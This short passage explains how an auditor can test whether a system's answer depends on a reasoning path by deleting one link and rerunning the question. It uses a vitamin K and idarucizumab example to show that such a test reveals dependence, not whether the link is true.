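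An auditor can test whether an answer depends on a path by deleting one of the path's links and running the question again. If the system still answers "vitamin K" after losing the only path to it, the answer doesn't depend on that path. If the answer changes, the link affected it, but this doesn't show that the link is true. Deleting the false link to idarucizumab would also change the answer.
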